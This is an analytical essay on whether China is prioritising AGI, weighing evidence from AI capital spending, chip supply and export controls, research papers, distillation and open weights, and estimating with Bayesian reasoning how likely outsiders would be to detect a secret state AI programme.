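The rating agency Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to make $140 billion to $165 billion of capital investments in 2026, up from about $65 billion in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (2026). Moody's expects the six largest American cloud companies to invest more than $785 billion, about five times as much. The $650 billion that Brookings counted covered only four companies and dates from earlier in the year.

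Chinese spending is growing quickly. 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026) puts Tencent and Alibaba's combined investment in the third quarter of 2026 at 131.9 billion yuan, or about $19.5 billion. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported in May that ByteDance was considering more than doubling its investment. The upper figure exceeds the company's 2025 profit of about $50 billion. Bloomberg reported that ByteDance aimed to lead the Chinese AI market and challenge American companies abroad, which a company could want without any interest in AGI.

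The gap in capital spending looked smaller in 2025 when measured as a share of revenue. The Daily Star's *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* cites a Morningstar forecast that Alibaba's capital spending would average about 15% of revenue over three years, compared with 21% in 2025 for Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Alibaba invested nearly 19% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but by then the American companies had also raised their spending sharply.

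The Chinese state's own spending is much harder to total. William Hannas, who led CSET's study of Chinese AI papers, told The Washington Times (2025) that nobody knows the exact figures. He estimated that 30% to 40% of government spending on reaching AGI may go to alternatives to large language models, such as brain-inspired AI. But he based this on the number of funding items in official documents, which counts a small grant the same as a computing cluster.

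The central government's AI investment fund started with 60 billion yuan, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. The state's total is larger because provinces usually have to add their own money to get a share of the fund. By comparison, Tencent alone invested about 81 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. Chan (2026) lists AI in robots and other machines as a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. Venture capital funds normally spread their money over many companies, though, rather than concentrating it as a crash programme would.

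Companies in China would probably have doubled their spending in 2026 whether or not anyone there put AGI first, because cloud customers wanted more computing than the companies could supply. The totals therefore barely change the odds that anyone in China puts AGI first, though they are strong evidence that China is competing for leadership in AI and good evidence that it is trying to catch up with the frontier.

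### What the largest programmes pay for

In January 2025 the Bank of China announced plans for 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) of funding to support what American Affairs calls "the full AI stack", from chips to applications. The plan is weak evidence that the state is pursuing AGI. The Bank of China is a state-owned commercial bank, not the central bank, and it expects to get its money back. That favours data centres and factories with paying customers over research that may never produce anything to sell. American Affairs doesn't mention any of the money being reserved for AGI, and the bank may not spend the full amount it announced.

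Alibaba's best-known commitment is to invest more than 380 billion yuan over three years in data centres and the equipment inside them, more than it spent on AI and cloud infrastructure in the previous ten. It rents out much of this computing to customers including AI labs, carmakers, banks and biotechnology firms, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Alibaba attributed the latest rise in its spending partly to higher prices for chip components, so some of the increase did not pay for more computing.

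Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has called superintelligence the ultimate goal, but he has also said that investment in AI computing should pay for itself within three years. A company that expects such a quick return isn't giving anything up for AGI. The losses of Alibaba's AI lab and Qwen apps, which it reports separately from its other businesses, are better evidence of ambition. They came to 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter, on revenue of only 4.4 billion. Even these losses are ambiguous, because they include the cost of answering Qwen users' questions.

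City subsidies sometimes show more directly how officials rank their goals. Hangzhou, home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, pays 1 million yuan to a company that makes its model open source and 5 million yuan for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry. Many cities also issue vouchers that typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting computers to train models. Beijing's vouchers cover 40% if the chips are Chinese and 30% if they are foreign. A city government that cared only about getting the best model soonest would have no reason to favor Chinese chips.

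### How many chips, and how busy they are

To estimate China's stock of AI chips, analysts have to add up the chips its companies bought legally, those smuggled in and those made by Chinese firms. They also have to decide whether to include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Production and sales are easier to estimate than the stock. Chan cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that Chinese-made chips took 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, about half of it from Huawei. Before 2023, Nvidia's share had been at least 90%.

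For 2026, Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips, and Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 chips. Comparing these numbers directly with American ones would be misleading, because each Chinese chip is much less powerful than Nvidia's best. Chinese factories also lack the most advanced chipmaking machines, so many of their chips are faulty.

Electrical capacity is another rough measure, although it covers data centres of every kind. The International Energy Agency put American capacity at 52 gigawatts and China's at 28 at the end of 2025. It expects America to have 100 gigawatts and China 67 by 2030. China's capacity would grow faster in percentage terms, but the absolute gap would widen from 24 gigawatts to 33, so people on either side of the argument can cite a comparison that supports them.

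China's computing is spread out partly by design. In 2022 the national planning agency began directing work from coastal cities to eight computing hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap power and land. The scheme predates ChatGPT, so analysts can infer little from it about what planners have wanted since, even though it looks unlike a crash programme. City vouchers also help keep chips scattered, because each city uses them to attract AI companies to its own data centres.

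The claim that many Chinese chips sit idle, which ChinaTalk's Skeptic relied on in early 2025, looks out of date. In May, GMT Eight's *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* (2026) reported Wu's statement that nearly all of Alibaba's server cards were in use. He had a reason to say so, since he was also suggesting that Alibaba might exceed its investment plan, but prices support his claim. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* reported that by late October a mainland seller was quoting roughly three times the previous year's price for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips.

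Chips in heavy use aren't necessarily training frontier models. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from a Bank of Finland research institute, cites a Chinese official who said that Chinese models were processing 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day in March 2026. The figure was about 100 billion at the start of 2024. That increase could explain the chip shortage even if nobody in China were pursuing AGI.

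### Unable or unwilling?

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) interprets the two countries' spending as reflecting different strategies, with the United States betting on the most capable models and China on using AI everywhere. Moody's attributes the spending gap to Chinese companies' smaller revenues and weaker finances. American export controls also help explain it, since Chinese companies can't spend money on chips that no one is allowed to sell them.

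If China wanted AGI above all but couldn't get enough chips, it would build smaller clusters, work hard on efficiency and look for routes to AGI that need less computing, such as robots. It would do much the same if it had no special interest in AGI. Kyle Chan lists both constraints and policy among the causes of China's approach, without trying to estimate how much each contributes. Low spending, small clusters and efficient models could all result from the chip shortage, so they may not be three separate signs that China is unwilling to race.

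A long chip shortage can also change what people want. Qian argues that Chinese companies short of chips have strong incentives to adopt theories of AGI in which computing power isn't decisive. Someone who sincerely believes that intelligence requires a body may have been drawn to the idea partly because China is good at making robots. If so, their lack of interest in giant clusters is genuine but might not outlast the shortage.

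Analysts should therefore concentrate on choices that the export controls leave open.

| What to watch | If China wants to race but can't | If it doesn't want to race | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips on offer | Officials let labs buy all they can | Officials limit purchases to protect Chinese chipmakers | Closer to the second |
| Scarce chips already in China | The state moves them to a few frontier labs | They stay with cloud companies and cities | Closer to the second |
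| Power and buildings | Sites for enormous clusters go up before the chips arrive | Capacity grows with demand | Unclear |
| New Chinese-made chips | Most go to training frontier models | Most go to customers and industry | Too early to tell |

The first row has the best evidence, because for much of 2026 Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip, in return for a 25% tariff. Beijing responded by limiting imports. In July, *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that Beijing was about to allow limited purchases, which analysts saw as a temporary way to relieve a shortage of training chips. A few days later, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) cited an American official as saying that very few H200s had arrived. ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips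 Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

By early November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips, enough for six clusters of 100,000, were waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports even though Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, two people familiar with the matter said in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate had said that Chinese companies would build clusters of that size if American controls did not stop them, but in this case Beijing stopped them.

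Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% probability that China's leaders put AGI first. The analyst thinks that leaders who did so would have held the chips back 25% of the time, and leaders with other priorities 75% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) Holding the chips back then lowers the probability from 50% to 25%. But leaders might put AGI first and expect it to take another fifteen years, in which case protecting Chinese chipmakers now would make sense. If such leaders would have held the chips back 60% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. The Hong Kong stockpile is therefore good evidence that Beijing is not hurrying to reach AGI within a few years, but weak evidence about its long-term aims.

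China's chip policy also shows that its leaders can organise a national effort when they want one. Chan describes the drive for a self-sufficient chip industry as "Manhattan Project-like", and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign controls. A state preparing for a later race to AGI would need this industry, but so would one that only wanted a secure supply of chips for its phones, cars and weapons.

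The H200 test ended in mid-November. On 16 November Washington announced draft rules to limit Chinese cloud companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Faces Proposed U.S. Chip Curbs as Cloud Growth Comes Into Focus*. The next day Nvidia's acting chief executive said the company would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If Chinese labs have few American chips in 2027, outsiders will again find it hard to tell how far Beijing is responsible.

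Alibaba's spending plans are easy to misread. China Daily's *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032* (2026) reported the target in September; it is more than two-thirds of the capacity all of China had at the end of 2025. Two months later, Wu said that Alibaba might reduce its long-term plans. He blamed changes in government policy on computing around the world and expected investment to peak in 2027 and early 2028. Someone who saw only the possible reduction could mistake it for a loss of interest in AI.

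The companies mostly can't buy the computing power they want, and the Chinese government has been unwilling to let them buy as much as Washington would allow. The fourth row of the table may soon become the most useful. "Domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected," Wu said in Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). American rules don't determine which Chinese companies get Chinese-made chips or what they use them for.

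### Counting papers on AGI

Published research gives outsiders another way to compare what people say with what they do. In a 2023 study, CSET researchers examined scientific papers to test Chinese scientists' statements that they were working toward AGI. They chose a dozen fields that might help overcome the limits of existing AI, including memory, reasoning, learning from a few examples and robots that learn from their surroundings. They searched academic databases in Chinese and English, and experts judged which results were relevant.

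The researchers then scored the papers and used the best ones to find others. A paper got two points if an expert considered it significant, and one point each for a highly ranked journal, national funding, many citations and many downloads. If a paper had at least three points, they searched for more work by its authors. They also searched for leading scientists, institutes' websites and conference papers. After several rounds of pruning, they had 850 papers from 2018 to 2022, by more than 2,000 authors at 370 Chinese institutions. Sixty-one discussed AGI in general.

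CSET states that five closely connected institutions in Beijing account for 587 of the papers, or 70%. But 587 is the sum of the five institutions' separate totals, so a paper with authors at two of them is counted twice. Such papers are likely because the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence works closely with Peking and Tsinghua universities, so the true share is probably lower.

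CSET had earlier identified 20 organisations as focused on AGI, based on their public statements. Seventeen of them appear in the collection, with an average of 25 papers each, compared with an average of about 4 across all Chinese institutions. This suggests that their statements matched their work. But the researchers had deliberately looked for scientists they knew from earlier studies, which would have raised these organisations' totals.

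CSET's study left out thousands of papers on routine applications, so the 850 papers it counted don't show what share of Chinese AI research leads toward AGI. CSET also didn't run the same searches for the United States or Europe. Any country with as many AI scientists as China would produce hundreds of papers on memory and reasoning, whatever its government wanted.

CSET acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce its experts' choices, that states may keep strategic research unpublished and that modelling human thought may not be the quickest route to AGI. Large language models were not a specific focus of the study, so it probably missed much of the work that now matters most to leading labs. The study is good evidence that many Chinese scientists take AGI seriously, but only slight evidence about the government's priorities. Repeating the searches each year would be more useful, especially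 if the results showed national funding moving toward these fields after a change of policy.

### Self-improvement without the name

Qian's 2026 essay suggests why keyword searches may miss important research. Chinese labs do some of the work that American labs call recursive self-improvement and regard as the path to AGI, but under other names. For example, when MiniMax announced that AI was writing most of its new code, the company said only that it was close to "infinite agent scaling".

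The Shanghai Innovation Institute is a clearer case. In September 2025 it described its system for training models on records of AI agents at work as a "self-evolving closed loop". Qian reports that the system discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute presented the work in terms of agents' abilities and the state's AI+ targets. A state-backed lab has to appeal to officials, so its wording is modest evidence that officials reward adoption more readily than AGI.

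Qian doesn't think the labs are hiding their ambitions. Automating programming and research saves time and money whatever a company believes about AGI. She therefore argues that analysts shouldn't judge China's determination by how often AGI appears in speeches and policy documents. By the same reasoning, if a purely commercial lab would also automate its coding, MiniMax's doing so is very weak evidence that it is pursuing AGI.

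Such research shows that a lab could move toward AGI faster than its public statements suggest, which matters for estimates of capability. To learn about the lab's intentions, an analyst would want to know how it divides scarce computing power between its own research and paying customers. A lab that turned customers away to keep its research agents running would be giving up income for progress. Analysts could see this in company accounts if computing for research and computing for customers were reported separately.

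### Copying American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, distilled its models on a large scale. OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns run through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

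In talks that July, before the advisory, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do use it, but that doesn't answer the complaint that Chinese companies broke American companies' terms of use. Officials would also have said this whether or not the state had encouraged the practice, so their reply is almost no evidence of their aims.

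The two governments' supporters also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap. Chan testified in April that he thought distillation could improve a model only to a limited extent, and pointed to original methods that Chinese labs had published and American researchers had recognised.

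Large-scale distillation is strong evidence that a lab wants to catch up with the frontier, but poor evidence that AGI is the priority. A company that only wanted a cheap chatbot would also copy the leading models, and one that wanted to reach AGI first would have to do more than copy. Distillation also saves computing power, so the chip shortage would encourage it in either case. Evidence that ministries had ordered or paid for the distillation campaigns would reveal more about the state's intentions than evidence of fake accounts, however many there were.

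### Giving models away

Many leading Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and adapt the models. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. People who doubt that China is racing often cite this openness, because a state that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would presumably not let its rivals download its best models.

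The argument is weaker while Chinese labs are behind. BOFIT cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models trail the leading American ones by about seven months. Publishing a model that far behind gives American labs little they don't already have, and it wins developers and attention for the lab that made it. Brookings describes the business plan as giving models away to sell services around them, although BOFIT notes that most of the profits are still to come. Open weights also make it harder for American companies to charge high prices, which a state in an AI race might welcome.

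Chinese labs' release of model weights is decent evidence against a secretive crash programme, but only slight evidence against AGI being a priority. The evidence would be much stronger if a Chinese lab took the lead and still published its best model. Hangzhou rewards open-source models, which suggests that local officials, at least, don't yet regard the weights as strategic secrets.

A change of policy would be harder to interpret. If Beijing restricted exports of advanced models, as it was reportedly considering in July 2026, it might want to protect a lead, or it might equally fear that criminals would use the models for hacking. Labs might also stop publishing because they wanted to charge for their best work. In each case outsiders could no longer test the models themselves, just when measuring Chinese labs' progress had become more important.

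## What secrecy could hide

ChinaTalk found no sign of a "whole nation" effort to build AGI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw nothing like a Manhattan Project. Such statements are common, and most are honest accounts of what outsiders can see. Their value as evidence depends on how likely outsiders were to notice a crash programme if China had one.

### What silence is worth

Call the analyst's prior probability of a programme *p*, and the probability that outsiders would have noticed it by now *d*. If there is no programme, there is nothing to notice. If there is one, outsiders still see nothing with probability 1 − *d*. After a period of silence, then:

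probability of a programme = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

An analyst might start with a 10% estimate that a rival state has a secret AI project, and put the chance that such a project would leave public signs, *d*, at 80%. If the analyst finds no signs, the estimate falls to 0.02 divided by 0.92, or about 2%. If *d* is only 30%, it falls to 0.07 divided by 0.97, or about 7%. The analyst could truthfully report "no sign" in both cases, but the estimate barely changes in the second.

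Finding no public evidence of a hidden programme can lower the probability that one exists or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it. Some people reason as if it could. Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told an audience in May 2025 that he assumed China's best AI was "behind the curtain", and according to The Washington Times he added that "we should assume that at all times". That may be a prudent rule for military planners, but it is a poor way to estimate whether a hidden programme exists, because a person who always assumes there is one learns nothing from failing to find it.

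A large programme would leave several kinds of trace, but a state that hides its power lines well will probably hide its recruitment well too, so the chances of noticing each trace are probably not independent. If they were, five traces with a 30% chance each would give an 83% chance of noticing at least one (*d*). Suppose instead that Beijing is equally likely to be careful, so that each trace has a 5% chance of being noticed, or careless, so that each has a 55% chance. The average for each trace is still 30%, but *d* falls to 60%. Finding no traces would then lower a 10% prior probability that the programme exists to about 4%, compared with 2% if the chances were independent. Nearly all of that 4% comes from the case in which Beijing is careful, and another year of looking in the same places would probably miss such a programme.

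The value of *d* also depends on when the programme began. A programme approved last month would have left almost nothing for outsiders to find, whereas one approved three years ago would have buildings they could see.

### How big a crash programme would be

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers an American national project that concentrates its chips on one training run. The run would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the capacity of all Chinese data centres at the end of 2025. A Chinese programme could be much smaller and still count as an AI Manhattan Project, but it would have to be large by Chinese standards to have any chance of overtaking American companies.

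For comparison, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (81,000 "H100-equivalents"). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

China's chip shortage makes a large project easier to see. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a site in Hebei province that uses almost as much power as Horinger for only 32,000 H100-equivalents, or about 5.3 kilowatts each. Alibaba probably fills the site with the weaker Nvidia H20, which would explain the difference. A programme that relied on such chips would need more buildings, cooling and electricity than an American one with the same computing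 power.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million are attributed to China without a named owner, and these could include several large clusters that nobody has identified.

People may be harder to hide than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to frontier AI. If a few hundred of the best in China left their companies within a year, their colleagues and the recruiters who compete for them would notice. Scher also expects AI systems to do a growing share of research, which would make this sign of a secret project weaker each year.

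### Finding data centres from above

Epoch AI finds most sites through news stories, company announcements and other databases, then studies them in commercial satellite images. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In China the substation is often inside a building, but cables still come out of it. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and use that to estimate how much power the computers use.

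At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023 after an official ceremony. The first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Epoch AI judged this partly from coloured smears on the cooling fans in satellite images. The smears appear when the blades are turning, because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. By August 2026 three buildings were running. For a fourth, Epoch AI relied on a local government announcement of a "completion acceptance filing" in September, and allowed Huawei three more months to install servers.

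Errors are moderate in estimates of power and larger in estimates of chips. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Horinger would mean roughly 120 to 240 megawatts. Errors can be much larger when analysts misidentify equipment. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. To estimate computing capacity from power, analysts usually have to infer which chips a site uses. The forecast for Horinger's next building also depends on a reported occupancy rate for the area's server racks.

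Images can also be out of date. When Epoch AI updated its Zhangbei page in July 2026, its newest picture of the site was almost seven months old.

Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are American, so coverage of China is probably lower. Even a good figure for China would measure only how much of an openly built industry Epoch AI had found so far, mostly by following public leads. It would not be a value for *d*, because a secret site would have no ceremony or published filing to follow.

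The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives some reason to think that images can be useful even without such leads. In case studies of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, the progress visible from space sometimes differed from what the companies had announced, so the images provided information that the announcements did not. The study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. It also acknowledges, as the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz pointed out in 2024, that the roof hides the chips from view.

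### Undeclared and scattered sites

Researchers who want a treaty on AI have studied how to find data centres that a government does not declare. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that how to find one depends mainly on its size.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
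| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling plant far too large for the building |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts or more | A campus that is difficult to conceal |

The 10-megawatt threshold is based on one small study, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Nobody was trying to hide those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government did try to hide its data centres, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

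A determined state could bury a data centre and generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors already used in aircraft carriers. Surveys that detect underground construction might not be able to tell a data centre from a bunker. The site would still have to release its heat, though, and a gigawatt of heat would be much harder to disguise than 100 megawatts.

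The other option is to scatter the chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines training runs divided among many small "islands" that exchange updates over ordinary networks. An island of 16 H100s uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, and runs day and night, whereas most businesses use far less power after closing. Parshall finds that an island with its own meter would be easy to pick out. In a similar effort, BC Hydro in British Columbia compared the electricity entering its local lines with the amount billed to customers to locate cannabis growers who were stealing power. There were some 4,000 such sites at the peak, and the company eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

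This method needs grid readings. In China, state companies hold them, and a crash programme would belong to the same state. Grid monitoring could therefore help Beijing catch a company that broke an agreement, or help foreign inspectors if Beijing let them in, but it adds nothing to *d* for an analyst in Washington today.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a joint American and Chinese effort with inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says it remains substantially uncertain about covert projects. Even if that figure is right, the remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, which could supply a serious project if one actor held most of them.

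### What leaves few traces

Outsiders are most likely to find an AGI programme's large sites. The decision to pursue AGI would leave almost no public evidence. If the Politburo's Standing Committee decided tomorrow to put AGI before everything else, only its seven members and their staff would know, and the first visible effects might be changes in budgets and chip allocations a year later.

Work on algorithms is nearly as hard to detect. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need a big cluster to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

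Beijing might not need a secret cluster to hide a national training project. Epoch AI acknowledges that it sometimes cannot tell who is using a data centre it has analysed in detail. Beijing could order the owners of the existing data centres at Horinger and Zhangbei to run one national project inside them, and satellites would show the same fans turning. The clues would instead be lost capacity for cloud customers, a jump in rental prices, and a fall in revenue that listed companies such as Alibaba would have to explain. A finished model would be even easier to keep secret, as in the most closed of ChinaTalk's scenarios.

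Separate values of *d* are therefore more useful than a single value. The values below are rough judgements for a programme that has been running for two years, and a reasonable person could put any of them 15 points higher or lower.

| What Beijing might be hiding | *d* | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A new training campus of a gigawatt or more | 85% | about 2% |
| Existing data centres reassigned to one AGI project | 40% | about 6% |
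| A decision, or a small research team | 10% | about 9% |

Finding no sign of a Manhattan Project is therefore good evidence against the first, but almost no evidence about the last. The next three cases suggest where such estimates tend to go wrong.

### The fission papers that stopped

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response. Western journals had stopped printing work on fission, and the leading physicists in the field seemed to have stopped publishing. Flyorov concluded that the research had become secret because it was heading toward a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

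Physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on fission in 1939, so the silence that followed raised the probability of a secret bomb programme. Suppose such a programme had an 80% chance of stopping publication, and the ordinary disruption of war had a 10% chance (both numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio would be 8, and someone who had thought a programme 20% likely should have raised their estimate to 67%.

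Flyorov was right about the physics and the secrecy, but the missing papers were weaker evidence of Washington's intentions. American physicists had organised a voluntary ban on publication in 1940, before their government had decided to build a bomb. The silence showed that scientists thought a bomb was possible and feared Germany would read their work. Moscow had better evidence, because in the autumn of 1941 Soviet spies had obtained a British report on the feasibility of a bomb.

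An analyst could apply Flyorov's test to China by listing its leading AI researchers and checking each year whether they still publish. The test needs a baseline. CSET's *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* calls its count of Chinese papers a "one-shot" effort in search of a long-term sponsor, and a single count can't reveal a decline.

Silence is also more common now for innocent reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety. A Chinese lab that stopped publishing might only be copying American business practice. Researchers from several rival labs going quiet in the same few months would be stronger evidence of hidden work, especially if they also disappeared from conferences. In late 2026 the leading Chinese labs were still releasing models and papers, so an analyst looking for this pattern would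 have found little sign of it.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme into the largest in history. Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines, ran much of the work. Together with its military partners, it employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

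Western governments had suspicions but badly underestimated the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found the explanation plausible. Satellite photographs could show the sites, but a factory that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines. Western intelligence agencies learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's second-in-command, reached the United States in 1992 and described much more.

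This case seems to weaken the usual argument that too many people would have to keep quiet. Tens of thousands of people worked for about 16 years before one of them told the West the essentials. Most knew only their own part, and few could travel.

China in 2026 is a more open society than the Soviet Union was, and its AI researchers are far better connected abroad. They change employers, have friends in California and talk to journalists. That supports a higher *d* for recruitment than the Soviet record would. But the Soviet case bears directly on the second row of the table, because foreigners knew where many of Biopreparat's buildings were but not what work was done inside. An analyst who took the Soviet case as the best precedent might lower *d* for reassigned data centres from 40% to 20%, and silence would then lower a 10% prior to about 8%.

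### A chipmaking machine in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters revealed that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the machine China most needs for making advanced chips. It prints patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines. The team included former ASML engineers, and some recruits worked under false names with matching identity cards. Huawei coordinated a network of companies and state institutes around the project. The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor and could generate the light, but it had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming to have them by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

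Outsiders knew that China wanted such a machine. Chinese plans had called for self-sufficiency in chips for years, foreign companies knew that Chinese firms were hiring their engineers, and Chinese scientists had filed patents on the light source. But outsiders did not know how far the work had got. The effort lasted about six years, and the news that the team had finished a prototype in early 2025 took most of a year to come out.

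The project shows that Chinese leaders can keep part of a national effort secret for years, which raises the chance that they could do the same for AGI. It came to light because people who knew about it talked to reporters, but this is only mildly reassuring about *d*, since the record omits any projects that reporters never hear about.

A production line would also be harder to hide than a prototype, which fits in one building. Koopmanschap and Barten think no one can yet make frontier chips in secret, because the factories are too large and complex. A secret AGI project would grow in a similar way when it moved from promising experiments to a full training run. Outsiders might therefore miss a programme's first few years and learn of it fairly quickly once it expanded, but by then the researchers might already have solved the hardest problems.

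### A narrower public record

Outsiders can see less of China than they could a few years ago. In spring 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, cut off many foreign universities' access to theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Wind, a financial data service, stopped giving some foreign customers information on company ownership. The Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies based on Chinese open sources, including CSET's, had helped provoke the restrictions. CSET had used the Chinese military's purchase notices to show that nearly all the AI chips it could identify in them were American designs. Foreign researchers have since found many procurement websites hard or impossible to open from abroad.

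Researchers also travel less freely. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and scientists to avoid visiting the United States, and other reports described limits on foreign travel by DeepSeek's staff.

A government would do all this with or without a secret AGI programme. China has restricted information on many subjects unrelated to AI, and for several months in 2023 it stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate. Officials may worry that American companies will hire their scientists, or that American authorities will have them arrested, as they did Huawei's finance chief in Canada in 2018. If restrictions like these are 80% likely with a programme and 60% likely without one, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3.

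Each closed database also lowers *d*, the chance that analysts would detect a programme if one existed, so finding no sign of one in 2026 is weaker evidence of absence than it was in 2021. If *d* has fallen from 60% to 40%, finding no sign now lowers a 10% prior to about 6%, rather than 4%. Counting the restrictions themselves as weak evidence of a programme raises the figure to about 8%.

Outsiders now know less about what China's ministries and armed forces buy, but its AI companies still publish models and receive foreign visitors, as Graylin found in Shanghai. Analysts who rely on the sources that remain open will tend to describe China's AI effort as more commercial than it is.

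### What secret sources can add

Defectors revealed the scale of Biopreparat, and spies told Moscow about the British bomb report. Human sources can reveal things satellites can't, such as what a building is for and what its owners have decided. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's own journal, argues that such sources will matter more as AI fills the information environment with disinformation and noise. The CIA has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Soviet case supports it.

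On 8 December 2026 The Washington Post reported that the CIA had begun giving top-secret intelligence on Chinese AI to American AI companies. According to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026), one current and two former officials confirmed the programme, and one of the former officials said the CIA had created a new unit to run it. The Post could not establish which companies take part or how detailed the briefings are. For decades the CIA had avoided passing foreign commercial secrets to American firms, and it would not say how the briefings fit with a 2022 presidential order against collecting such secrets to pass on. *China 'gravely concerned' by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused American agencies of stealing trade secrets.

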